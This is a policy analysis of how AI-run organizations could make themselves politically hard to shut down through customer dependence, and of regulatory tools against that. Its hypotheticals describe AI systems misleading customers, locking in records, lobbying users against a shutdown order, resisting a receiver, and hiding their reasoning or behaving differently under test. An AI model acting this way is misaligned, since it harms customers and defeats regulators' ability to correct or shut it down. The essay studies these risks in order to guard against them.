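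The fourth premise has the least support. The essay supports its figure of 25% to 30% only with a general appeal to history, and the persuasion experiments found moderate changes of opinion that mostly disappeared within months, nothing like mass conversion. However, those experiments did not follow people through a year of daily conversation with the same AI. The persona cases show that some users have become devoted to their chatbots, but these users appear to be a small minority.

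An AI could be politically hard to shut down with far less than a mass movement behind it. Our legislator would lose her seat if just over one in thirty of the service's users turned against her, and those users could be ordinary people who didn't want to find another accountant. The essay may therefore be right about why an AI would seek support but exaggerate how much devotion it would need.

One reader objected that an AI could win public favor without secretly planning to. A company could deliberately use its AI for that purpose, or a system trained to please people could drift into it. The author agreed that the original argument was too narrow to cover a company giving the order.

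### Dependence that nobody planned

Suppose an AI runs an accounting service, and its owner rewards it for the share of customers who renew. It tests a version that lets customers download all their records in a standard format, and 85% renew. It then tests a version that makes the records awkward to move, and 92% renew, so it keeps that one. Its customers now have more to lose if a government closes the service, even though the AI chose the version only to raise renewals, not to gain political support.

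Human managers make the same choice all the time. An AI could test thousands of such changes in the time it takes managers to discuss one, and no employee would be there to object that customers ought to be able to leave. It might also find changes that bring customers back even though they don't enjoy them, since people can grow attached to a chatbot even as they like it less. A system rewarded only for return visits would treat those changes as successes.

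Regulation could then favor the services with the most dependent customers. Suppose there are 100 AI services, and half have dependent customers. Each year governments close 5% of those services and 20% of the others, because closing a service that customers depend on causes more trouble. After five years, about 39 services with dependent customers and 16 without them would remain. The share with dependent customers would have grown from 50% to 70%, although none of the services had lobbied anyone.

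These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The contrast between saccharin and cyclamate suggests that officials find it harder to remove something people can't replace. But customers who feel trapped may welcome a regulator, as people do with their electricity company. The accounting service that makes records awkward to move would keep more customers, but fewer of them might support it. A service would be better protected if people relied on it because it was good than if they merely couldn't leave.

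### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process on a much larger scale. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI trying to take it from them. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need their labor. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, but that reason would be much weaker if its revenue came from AI companies instead.

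Each of these systems affects the others. If companies profit by replacing workers, they can spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could protect themselves just by making each AI do what its owner intends.

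An AI-run organization with loyal customers could easily fit into this cycle. It might use the money it saves on wages to cut prices, which would attract more customers. More customers would make officials more cautious, and the organization would keep growing. As it became a normal part of life, fewer people would think of it as something a government might ban.

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about a world that no longer needs people, but this organization needs them as customers and voters. That gives customers some power over it, since they could leave or ask for stricter rules, as Uber's riders apparently did. But their power depends on having money and votes that the organization wants. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people get their spending money by working. If AI took over enough of that work, many customers would have less to spend, and the organization would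 have less reason to please them.

This argument is theoretical, and earlier automation did not have this result because workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could eventually compete with people at almost any mental task. Even if they are right, a single popular AI-run company would be far from the outcome they fear.

### Do rival AI services prevent this?

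Competition should at least stop one organization from being the only persuasive voice. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. In a direct comparison with a campaign video about immigration, conversations with four of the models raised support for the policy by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for the video. The models' individual effects ranged from 19 to 22 points. A taxi drivers' union or a human-run insurer opposing an AI-run organization could therefore use a model nearly as persuasive as that organization's.

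An AI-run organization might not need a model from one of the big companies. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model.

The union would still have to find people willing to talk to its AI, while the organization could speak to its own customers whenever they logged in. The companies that supply the models could also favor one side. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to the best AI, its makers could decide which positions it would argue for. A union might find that every leading model tended to avoid arguing for a ban on AI-run companies.

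Rivals also give customers an alternative. If three AI accountants offer much the same service and can read each other's records, a government can close one without causing much distress. The other two might even support the closure, since they would pick up its customers. Such competition is probably the best protection against any single AI-run organization becoming politically untouchable.

Competition is much less help if the government wants to restrict all three AI-run insurers. Their customers would have no similar service to switch to, and the companies would share a reason to oppose the restrictions. They could attack one another's prices all year and still tell their customers the same thing about a bill requiring human managers. Competition may also have led all three to become AI-run, since each would have feared falling behind the others.

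## How can regulators act against a service that many people depend on?

When customers have no similar service to switch to, a government may do better to keep the service going and replace whoever runs it.

Banking regulators have acted many times against banks that many people depend on. When they closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, many startups could not reach the money they needed for payroll. That weekend thousands of founders and executives signed a petition from the startup investor Y Combinator asking the government to protect the bank's depositors, but not its shareholders or managers. Customers did little to defend the people who had been running the bank. On Monday customers could use their accounts again, at a new bank that the government ran until it found a buyer two weeks later.

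Most users of an AI service would probably accept a new operator, as American TikTok users did when the app changed owners. This works less well when people are attached to a particular model. The Keep4o campaigners still had ChatGPT after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, but they did not think of the new model as the same companion. A new operator could satisfy such users by keeping the old model, unless the model itself had caused the harm.

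Replacing the operator of a human-run company usually removes the people who made the bad decisions, but an AI-run organization could change owners while the same AI kept making the same decisions. A regulator therefore has to specify whether the owner, the model, or the model's instructions and rewards must change. If an AI misled customers because doing so raised renewals, it will probably keep misleading them under a new owner who still rewards it for renewals.

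### Remedies, from fines to shutdown

A fine is usually the mildest remedy, because the service continues and the organization only has to pay. Uber treated fines in Paris as a cost of doing business, and an AI that manages for profit might do the same. A misleading practice that earns $1 million a month is still profitable if it brings a $5 million fine once a year. Human managers might end the practice anyway because they fear for their careers. A fine is also weak against a company that rents its computers and pays out its profits every month, since it may own very little that regulators could seize.

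Regulators can also let a service keep running but impose conditions on it. After Wells Fargo employees opened accounts in customers' names without permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing for seven years, starting in 2018. An AI-run organization could comply with some conditions within a day, because one change to its instructions could apply to every conversation. But if the regulator ordered it to stop recommending a product, the AI might get the same sales by listing that product first. The regulator would have to read the new instructions and also check the results, perhaps by posing as a customer.

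An outside monitor watches a company for a court or regulator and reports on what it does. Monitors usually read documents and interview staff. At an AI-run organization, the monitor would also need the AI's logs, a copy of the system to test, and advance notice of any changes. Skyfall's Steve-001 can rewrite its own code, so a quarterly report might describe a version that no longer existed. The organization would also need at least one person with the authority to fix what the monitor found.

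A court can go further and put its own manager, often called a receiver, in charge. At an ordinary company, the receiver inherits the staff. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, offered the bank's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay. At an AI-run company, the receiver would inherit passwords, cloud accounts and an AI that might not accept the receiver's instructions. If no person knew how to run the business, the receiver would have to rely on the AI the court distrusted.

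The 2024 bankruptcy of Synapse suggests how hard it could be for regulators to act against such a service. Synapse kept the records for apps that held customers' savings at several banks. When it collapsed, more than 100,000 people lost access to their money. The court's trustee, a former head of the FDIC, estimated that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed. Synapse had let its last employees go before she began, so she had few people to ask about the records.

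When regulators transfer a service to another operator, the owners can lose the whole business while customers notice very little. This makes transfer attractive against a popular service, because the owners, who lose most, have far fewer votes than the customers. It requires a successor ready to take over, records the successor can read, and a legal right to use them. An organization that rents its model from a large AI company may be unable to transfer the model. The best-prepared successor may also be the organization's biggest competitor, which would then have even more people depending on it.

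In a phased withdrawal, the organization stops accepting new customers and closes by a set date. Human staff tend to leave a company that is about to close, whereas an AI can keep working until the last day. It can also spend the remaining months asking customers to help save the organization. American regulators could not simply forbid these appeals, because companies have free speech rights. They could probably require the organization to tell its customers accurately when the service will end and why.

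Immediate shutdown needs the least cooperation from the organization. The company that hosts its computers or supplies its model can often cut it off, though an organization with copies at several hosts would take longer to stop. Immediate shutdown is the right remedy if every further day does grave harm. But it can lock customers out of their own records, and investigators may lose evidence if they have not copied the logs.

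### Living wills for banks

Financial regulators have had more practice than most at closing firms without abandoning their customers. Since the 2008 crisis, large American banks have had to write resolution plans, often called living wills. A plan explains how the bank could fail without seriously damaging the financial system. It lists the bank's critical operations, along with the staff, computer systems and contracts each one needs, and describes how each operation could be sold or wound down.

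Regulators review these plans and can send them back. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026) announced the results for plans that banks had submitted the previous October. *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that regulators doubted American Express's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiencies in any of the 15 plans.

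The FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, wants banks' resolution plans to contain less narrative. *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (Sanneh, 2026) describes his aim of giving the agency rapid access to critical operational data when a bank fails. Asking for data over narrative seems even more sensible for an AI-run organization, because it could write a 5,000-page plan in an afternoon. Later the same month, the FDIC proposed reducing planning requirements for big banks (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*).

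It is hard to tell how well the plans work because regulators have seldom followed one closely. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan only three months before it failed. Swiss officials had spent years preparing for the failure of Credit Suisse, but when the bank got into trouble in March 2023, the government arranged a sale to its rival UBS over a weekend. The preparation may still have helped, since officials who have studied a bank know which parts of it must keep running.

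A failing bank is also easier to act against than a profitable company that has broken the law. The bank has run out of money or is about to, so its managers can't do much to resist. An AI-run organization could keep collecting subscriptions while it fought a regulator's order in court and asked its customers for support. The FDIC has an insurance fund to protect depositors while it looks for a buyer for the bank, but customers of AI services have no such fund.

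### Critical suppliers in the EU and the UK

Banks also depend on technology companies, and European regulators have begun to plan for the loss of those too. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm that uses an outside technology supplier for an important function must have an exit plan and test it. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data to another supplier or do the work itself. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

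The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets regulators designate some of financial firms' technology suppliers as critical. Regulators consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that officials began with the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. Suppliers could respond before the final decision. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

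The regulator in charge of a critical supplier can demand documents, inspect its premises and summon its representatives to explain themselves. If the supplier refuses, the regulator can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is about $274,000 a day, or about $50 million over six months, which is 0.5% of its annual revenue.

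Those fines apply when a supplier withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on what it has done, but not when it rejects a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't, and the regulator can publicize an inadequate answer. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier, but the regulators must consider the disruption and give the banks time to move.

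DORA's strongest power works through a supplier's customers, which are regulated firms with exit plans. A regulator could hardly order five million patients to stop using an app. DORA also has limited reach abroad, because inspectors need the supplier's consent to visit premises outside the EU, and the local authorities must not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers.

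The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four, all subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight of them began on July 13, 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other firms in November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

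The Bank of England (2024) and two other regulators set out what these suppliers must do:

- Within three months of designation, assess how well they meet the rules, and repeat the assessment every year.
- Within 12 months, map the people, technology and other suppliers behind each important service, and prepare a playbook for handling incidents.
- Decide how much disruption to each service is tolerable, including at least one limit on time.
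- Plan for the orderly end of each service, and its transfer where applicable, and return customers' data in an accessible form.

The duty to plan for the end of a service applies whatever the cause, including enforcement action by a regulator. But a supplier need not hand over more of its intellectual property than an orderly transition requires. For an AI service, the main dispute could be whether a successor needs the model or can do the work with the customers' records alone.

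The UK rules are also written for suppliers with human staff. The supplier's contact person for regulators must be an employee or a member of its governing body, and must be reachable out of hours during an incident. On request, this person must put regulators in touch with the company's experts and decision-makers. An AI-run organization could appoint a human director as its contact person, but there might be no human decision-maker for the director to refer regulators to.

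Neither regime yet covers specialist AI developers. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the EU list. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that such companies would probably qualify in the future but gave no timetable. None of the UK's nine suppliers is mainly an AI developer, although the big cloud companies also sell AI services.

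Financial firms already rely on AI that they don't control. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 53% of the most important AI systems at UK financial firms included third-party AI (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a warning in a European Central Bank paper that firms can share the same risk even when they use a technology for different tasks.

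A Paris official said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the EU regime. Being designated critical might reassure their banking customers. It could also strengthen the companies politically, because a government will find it awkward to close a company it has formally called critical.

The regimes are too new to show whether regulators could remove a supplier that much of the financial system depends on. The first UK suppliers have until July 2027 to finish their maps and playbooks. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a large cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms, but an outage ends when engineers fix the fault. Both regimes also concentrate on keeping services running, so an extremely reliable supplier that deceived people every day might still meet most of its duties.

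### What regulators lose without employees

Employees often tell regulators where to look. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, two employees of the blood-testing company Theranos, helped expose its unreliable tests. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 frauds for a 2024 report and found that tips had uncovered 43% of them. About half of the tips came from employees. Most of these frauds were against the employer, so the figures may differ when a company deceives its customers.

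Suppose 200 employees know about a deception and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If only three people know, the chance is 3%. Running 200 copies of an AI would not provide 200 separate chances, because copies of the same model tend to behave alike.

Employees also make good witnesses. Three close colleagues of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pleaded guilty and testified against him. Prosecutors can offer a person a lighter sentence in return for truthful testimony, but they have nothing comparable to offer an AI. They could still question it, though its owner might have altered it since the events.

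A clerk can refuse to shred documents, or resign and tell a reporter. An AI can also refuse, and developers train their models to reject many illegal requests. But the owner can try a different model the same afternoon, and people outside the company may never hear about the refusal.

Finally, prosecutors may not know whom to charge. American courts usually decide whether a company has committed a crime by asking what its employees or agents knew and intended. If an AI discovered by trial and error that it could get more renewals by misleading customers, perhaps no person intended the deception. A regulator could still bring a civil case, since advertising can be unlawfully deceptive even if nobody meant to deceive. But an owner who had not been involved in the details would have little reason to fear prison.

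In other ways an AI-run organization could be much easier to investigate. People make many decisions in conversations that nobody records, whereas an AI system can keep every message, instruction and earlier version of itself. Investigators could also test the system directly. For example, they could compare the advice it gives to 10,000 invented customers who differ only in age, a test they could not run under identical conditions on human sales staff.

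The logs are useful only if someone other than the AI controls them, and they may not show why it acted. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, when hints influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, the model mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Investigators should therefore trust records of what a system did more than its account of its reasons. They also need to know what to search for among perhaps billions of messages, and at a human-run company, a whistleblower often tells them.

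### An order to stop, with and without a plan

Suppose an AI-run firm with three employees handles medical appointments and benefit claims for five million people. Some clinics pay it a commission. Investigators find that it has been telling patients no earlier appointment is available when a clinic that doesn't pay has one. Customers book 2.5 million appointments a month, and the firm misleads the patient in one of every 50 bookings, or 50,000 people a month. It also files forms for 1.2 million people whose benefits stop unless they renew every six months, so 200,000 forms are due each month. These figures are invented.

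The firm will mislead about 1,700 more people each day the regulator waits, so the regulator orders it to stop at midnight, without a transfer plan.

On the first day, about 83,000 people who would have used the firm to book an appointment have to call a clinic instead. Existing appointments still stand, but many patients can't check where or when they are. The regulator has no list of customers, so it can't warn the 6,700 people whose forms are due that day. The firm's three employees can't answer everyone's questions. If the firm knew the order was coming, it probably used its last message to tell customers whom to blame.

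By the end of the first week, reporters can easily find people the order has hurt, while most of the patients the firm misled still don't know it. The firm asks a court to suspend the order, and legislators start calling the regulator. Five million customers would average about 11,500 per congressional district, so the legislator who won by 8,000 votes would lose if just over a third of the customers in her district switched to her opponent. It is hard to imagine that many people switching over a taxi app, but easier if they have lost their benefits.

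Such a failure can quickly affect patients. In February 2024 a cyberattack disabled Change Healthcare, which processes claims between American medical providers and insurers. The following month, the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care.

After a month, officials may let the firm restart in exchange for promises to follow the rules. The firm would have shown that the government could not manage without it, so the next shutdown order would be less believable. If officials hold out, the pressure may ease as customers find other help, as Indian TikTok users did when they moved to other apps. But people who are very ill or have nobody to help them with forms will find it hardest to switch.

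Now suppose the firm had to prepare a transfer plan before it grew so large. Every night, a standby operator receives a copy of appointments and claims. Customers have agreed to let the operator use their records if the regulator activates the plan, and the benefits agency has already approved the operator to file forms.

On the first day, a court-appointed manager takes control of the firm's accounts, copies its logs and disconnects its AI from customers. The standby operator tells all five million people what has happened and files the forms that are due. It postpones routine bookings for a few days. During the first week, it concentrates on people with urgent treatment or approaching deadlines, and finds that some of the records are incomplete. By the end of the month, it is serving everyone. Some customers still complain that the new assistant is colder than the old one and doesn't remember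 their children's names.

If a fifth of the forms are late without a plan and one in 50 with it, the running totals look like this:

| Time since the order | Forms due | Late without a plan | Late with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 6,700 | 1,300 | 130 |
| First week | 47,000 | 9,300 | 930 |
| First month | 200,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |

Even with the plan, 4,000 people have their benefits interrupted, and some of them will blame the regulator. But the firm can no longer argue that its customers will lose the service unless it stays in charge. This weakens the firm's position even before the regulator issues an order, because the firm knows the regulator could carry one out.

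The plan might also fail. A standby operator that has never served more than a few thousand people could collapse on the first morning. The regulator would learn more from moving 50,000 customers to it for a weekend than from reading the plan. The regulator would also have to check whether the standby operator takes commissions from clinics. If it does, it might still wrongly tell patients that there are no earlier appointments, even if the transfer goes perfectly.

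## What rules could keep customer dependence from becoming political protection?

A transfer plan helps once regulators have decided to act against a service. Other rules could work earlier, by changing what customers know about a political fight or how much they could lose in it. Such rules need care, because customers have a right as citizens to defend a service they value.

Pressure from customers can also improve the law. Uber's petitions coincided with stricter safety rules for riders. Kang also points to Miami-Dade County, Florida, where passengers once had to request any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour in advance. Uber began operating there despite the rule. In January 2016 the chairman of the county commission, a former taxi driver, proposed strict rules for ride-hailing. Uber emailed its customers, and his office was soon getting five to ten calls an hour. He withdrew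 the proposal within days, and the county later dropped many of its rules for both taxis and ride-hailing.

A company's customers can also lose a political fight. Later that year Uber and Lyft put their case to voters in Austin, Texas, lost by 56% to 44%, and left the city. Surveys found that most residents managed without much trouble, partly because other companies accepted the city's rules and replaced them. Kang considers even a defeat like this healthy, because officials had to find out what the public wanted.

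However, customers' support may not reflect what they want. In Miami, Uber told customers that a proposal would make it impossible for the company to keep operating, and few of them could have checked whether that was true. Customers may support a company because they believe a false claim, do not know who is sponsoring a campaign, or cannot leave.

### Three customers with the same request

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill to close any online accounting service that has no licensed human accountant in charge. An AI-run service asks its customers to object, and three of them write to their legislator.

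Ana has read the bill. The service saves her bakery $3,000 a year, and she keeps her own copy of her records. She could switch tomorrow but would rather not. Ben thinks the bill would outlaw all accounting software, because the service's AI told him so. Carla has read the bill and rather likes it, but the service holds six years of her records in a format no other company can read. Rebuilding them would take her 80 hours.

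Kang's argument fits Ana well. A legislator who ignored her letter because a company had prompted it would be ignoring an informed voter, and most people need a prompt before they write to anyone. Ben has the same right to write, but he is wrong about what the bill would do. If someone corrected him, he might agree with Ana or with the bill's sponsors.

Carla is harder to classify. She is right that the bill would take up two weeks of her working time. But she wrote her letter because leaving the service would be hard, not because she values staying, and she would happily withdraw the letter if she could take her records elsewhere.

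The legislator can't tell Ana, Ben and Carla apart from their letters. Suppose 1,000 customers write, of whom 200 are like Ana, 300 like Ben and 500 like Carla. If somebody corrected the false claim and freed the records, between 200 and 500 would still object, depending on what the misinformed customers decided. The legislator would still face a real constituency, but a much smaller one than she thought.

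### Who organized the letters?

One remedy is to make companies report when they organize messages to officials, how much they spend and what they tell people. A legislator who knew that the accounting service had prompted all three letters could at least ask what it had told its customers.

Washington State already requires the sponsor of a grassroots lobbying campaign, meaning one that urges the public to influence legislation, to register and report its spending once it passes a fairly low threshold. Federal disclosure law mainly covers lobbyists' own contacts with officials. In 2007 the Senate removed a provision that would have extended that law to paid grassroots campaigns, after conservative groups and the American Civil Liberties Union objected.

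They objected that reporting rules discourage ordinary activism. A tenants' association might stay quiet rather than risk a fine for a late form, while a company like Uber has lawyers to file it. A higher threshold would spare small groups, but a threshold in dollars could miss an AI-run organization altogether, because its AI could bring up a bill with a million customers during their usual conversations at almost no extra cost. A better rule would base the threshold on how many people the organization contacted. The organization would also have to file the instructions it gave its AI, because the AI might give each customer a different argument, leaving no single script to file.

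American courts have generally tolerated lobbying disclosure. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a federal lobbying law, which it read as covering artificially stimulated letter campaigns. But in 2021 it struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their major donors' names. A rule that identified the company behind a campaign would therefore be legally safer than one that exposed individual supporters.

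Disclosure would have added little to the fights over Uber and TikTok, because everyone knew who had sent the messages. It matters more when sponsors stay in the background, as the soft drink companies did when their trade group signed the saccharin advertisements. Disclosure also doesn't correct false claims. Learning who was paying for the campaign might make Ben more suspicious, but he would still be wrong about the bill.

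### Political appeals inside a product

In May 2024, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to examine TikTok's pop-ups. Their letter alleged that the pop-ups contained false information and gave callers a script. Some users had reported that they could return to their videos only by calling Congress or restarting the app. The letter also described calls from children, including one who threatened suicide, although TikTok said it had aimed the message at adults.

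The committee's leaders asked about two laws. One requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13, and TikTok had asked callers for their ZIP codes. The other prohibits deceptive or unfair practices in commerce. Much of the evidence came from press reports and social media posts, so an investigator would have had to establish what users saw.

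Even if TikTok's message was false, the FTC would have had trouble punishing the company for it. A false claim that persuades someone to buy a subscription has much less constitutional protection than one that persuades her to call Congress. In a 1961 Supreme Court case, railroads had secretly sponsored apparently independent groups to campaign for laws against competing truckers. The Court disapproved of the deception but held that antitrust law did not apply to an effort to influence legislation.

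A ban on all political messages inside a product would probably fail too. New York barred utilities from including leaflets on controversial public issues with their bills, after the electricity company Consolidated Edison had used its bills to promote nuclear power. Most of its customers had no other electricity company, which put them in much the same position as Carla. The Supreme Court still struck down the ban in 1980, partly because customers could throw the leaflets away. Six years later it ruled that California could not make a utility send out a consumer group's newsletter with its bills. A rule that made the accounting service show Ben its opponents' arguments might fail for the same reason.

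Regulators have more room to restrict how a service delivers its appeals. They could prohibit any message, political or commercial, that locks customers out until they respond. Carla can throw away a leaflet, but she can't run her payroll while a message blocks it. Regulators could also bar the service from using a customer's accounts to choose which political argument to show her unless she had agreed to that use.

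Since October 2025, European Union rules on political advertising have covered paid and in-house campaigns to influence legislation as well as elections. Advertisers must identify themselves and get people's explicit, separate consent before using their personal data to target them online. The main objection is that such rules also drive out legitimate messages. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, which made it harder for small campaigns to reach voters.

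Conversations are harder to regulate than pop-ups. If Ana asks the AI how the bill would affect her bakery, it should be able to answer. A rule could allow answers and restrict unprompted appeals, but the service could get around it by putting a "Will my account change next year?" button on every page.

### Taking the records elsewhere

Carla mainly needs a way to leave her accounting service. Data portability would let her move a copy of her records to a competitor. Interoperability would let different services work together, as phone networks do when a customer of one company calls a customer of another. She could then use two accounting services at once, and it would hardly disturb her if one shut down.

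Fewer users might vote to protect a service if they could easily move their records. The legislator who won by 8,000 votes would lose her seat if 5% of a service's 120,000 users in her district switched their votes to her opponent. Suppose only 1% would switch if most users could move their records in an afternoon. She would lose 1,200 voters to her opponent and still win by 5,600 votes.

Since 2018, Europeans have had a right to data portability, which lets them ask a company for a machine-readable copy of the personal data they gave it. The right doesn't cover the company's inferences, which for an AI accountant might include what it has learned about classifying a customer's expenses. China now requires companion services to let users copy and delete their chat histories, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the rules by the law firm City-Yuwa.

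The main objection is privacy, because data that moves easily can reach the wrong people. Facebook once let outside apps collect information about users' friends, and Cambridge Analytica obtained much of its data that way. Carla's records include her employees' wages and her suppliers' prices. A fraudster who tricked the service into exporting those records would harm people who had never used it. Interoperability can also slow improvements if competitors must agree on a new format before any of them can use it.

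Some things customers depend on, such as a relationship with an AI persona, can't be exported. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) reports that on July 15, 2026, China's two largest AI platforms shut down customized personas that millions of people had built relationships with. Users had ten days' notice. Another model could read someone's old chats and imitate the persona's manner, but many of GPT-4o's defenders did not accept an imitation. A government could make companies keep retired models running or license them to someone else, but that would be expensive, and it would be a mistake if the model had been harming people.

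### Chatbots that encourage attachment

The Chinese platforms closed the personas on the day new national rules for human-like AI services took effect. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules protect adults as well as children. A provider may not indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind them how long they have been chatting, and it may not prolong a conversation to keep them from leaving. It may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

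Officials can suspend new registrations and can close a service that refuses to correct a violation. The highest fine, 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), would hardly trouble a large company. The rules also prohibit content that violates "socialist core values", so officials could use them to control political speech as well as emotional dependence.

California considered limits for all users but has so far concentrated on children. A March 2025 draft of its first companion chatbot law, which appears in LegiPlex's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the chatbot more.

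The legislature dropped both limits before the law passed that October. The final text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), required companies to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm. They also had to tell users that a chatbot was not human if a reasonable person might be misled. At least every three hours, they had to remind users they knew to be minors to take a break.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law for users under 18, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. The law commemorates Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), OpenAI supported it. Its main requirements take effect on July 1, 2027.

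GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from:

- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging a child from taking breaks
- claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child
- presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship

By default, a child may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is off. Only a parent can change these settings. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and families can sue over actual harm. Adults get the children's safeguards only if a company chooses not to determine its users' ages, in which case it must apply them to everyone.

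These laws could reduce relational attachment, but they largely don't cover instrumental dependency. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, and China's rules exclude work assistants, so neither would help Carla. California's law also bars a chatbot from asking a child for money to keep their relationship going, but it doesn't specifically prohibit the chatbot from asking the child to write to a legislator for the same reason.

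The usual objection is that such rules remove useful services along with harmful ones. According to Newsday, the industry said a broader bill on children's chatbots, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have removed AI tutoring systems. The objection is stronger for adults, because some lonely people may reasonably prefer a chatbot to no company. The closures in China presumably took companions away from many people who were doing well with them.

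Regulators may also target the wrong designs. For example, a ban on excessive flattery might miss moderate relationship-seeking, which created more attachment than the intense kind in Kirk's trials.

### Permission to grow

A government could also act before many customers depend on a service. It could require a license at launch, or limit the number of users until the service passes a review. The review might check that customers can export their records and that another operator could take over, which is what resolution plans are meant to ensure for banks.

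China's rules for AI companions contain a mild version of such a rule. A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Officials therefore get information while the service is still fairly small, although it can keep growing during the review. A fixed threshold also suits fast-growing companies better than an annual review. Kang recounts that Uber expanded from 60 cities to 250 between 2013 and 2014.

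The taxi medallion is an older and stricter example. Many American cities required a medallion for each cab and limited the number they issued. New York applied the same idea to ride-hailing in August 2018, when it stopped issuing most new licenses for ride-hailing cars. Mayor de Blasio had dropped his first plan for a cap three years earlier.

A cap on growth is easier to pass than a ban because nobody loses a service they already have. Under New York's cap, existing cars stayed on the road, and many drivers welcomed the prospect of less competition. People who would have used the additional cars had no particular reason to know they were affected. A bad cap can also last for decades, because the people it excludes are as hard to organize as Waymo's future passengers in Washington, D.C.

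Delay can be very costly. Suppose an AI service saves each customer $200 a year and would quickly attract a million customers, but a cap holds it to 100,000 for two years while the government reviews it. The other 900,000 people miss out on $360 million in savings. Now suppose the government caps ten such services, and the review prevents one from doing serious damage while the other nine prove harmless. The nine delays cost $3.24 billion, so the harmful service would have to cost each of its million customers more than $3,240 for the caps to be worthwhile. If the review took three months instead of two years, that figure would fall to $405.

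The calculation supports short reviews with firm deadlines, used only for services that could do serious harm, such as medical claims processing. It leaves out the political benefit of being able to close a bad service later, which is hard to quantify.

Licensing also gives established companies a way to block newcomers. Before Uber let people drive passengers in their own cars, it lobbied local governments to prosecute Lyft for doing so, and its chief executive called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor", as Kang recounts. An AI-run organization could also evade a cap on users by splitting into several companies. If the limit were 100,000 monthly users, it could set up ten companies with 99,000 each, all using copies of the same AI. Regulators would need to combine the user counts of companies with the same owner, and perhaps of companies using the same model.

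### What would change the three letters?

Each rule affects Ana, Ben and Carla differently:

| Rule | Ana, well served | Ben, misinformed | Carla, unable to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of sponsors | Legislator learns who prompted her | Has reason to check the claim | Legislator learns who prompted her |
| Limits on in-product appeals | May hear less about the bill | Faces less pressure to act on the claim | Can keep working without responding |
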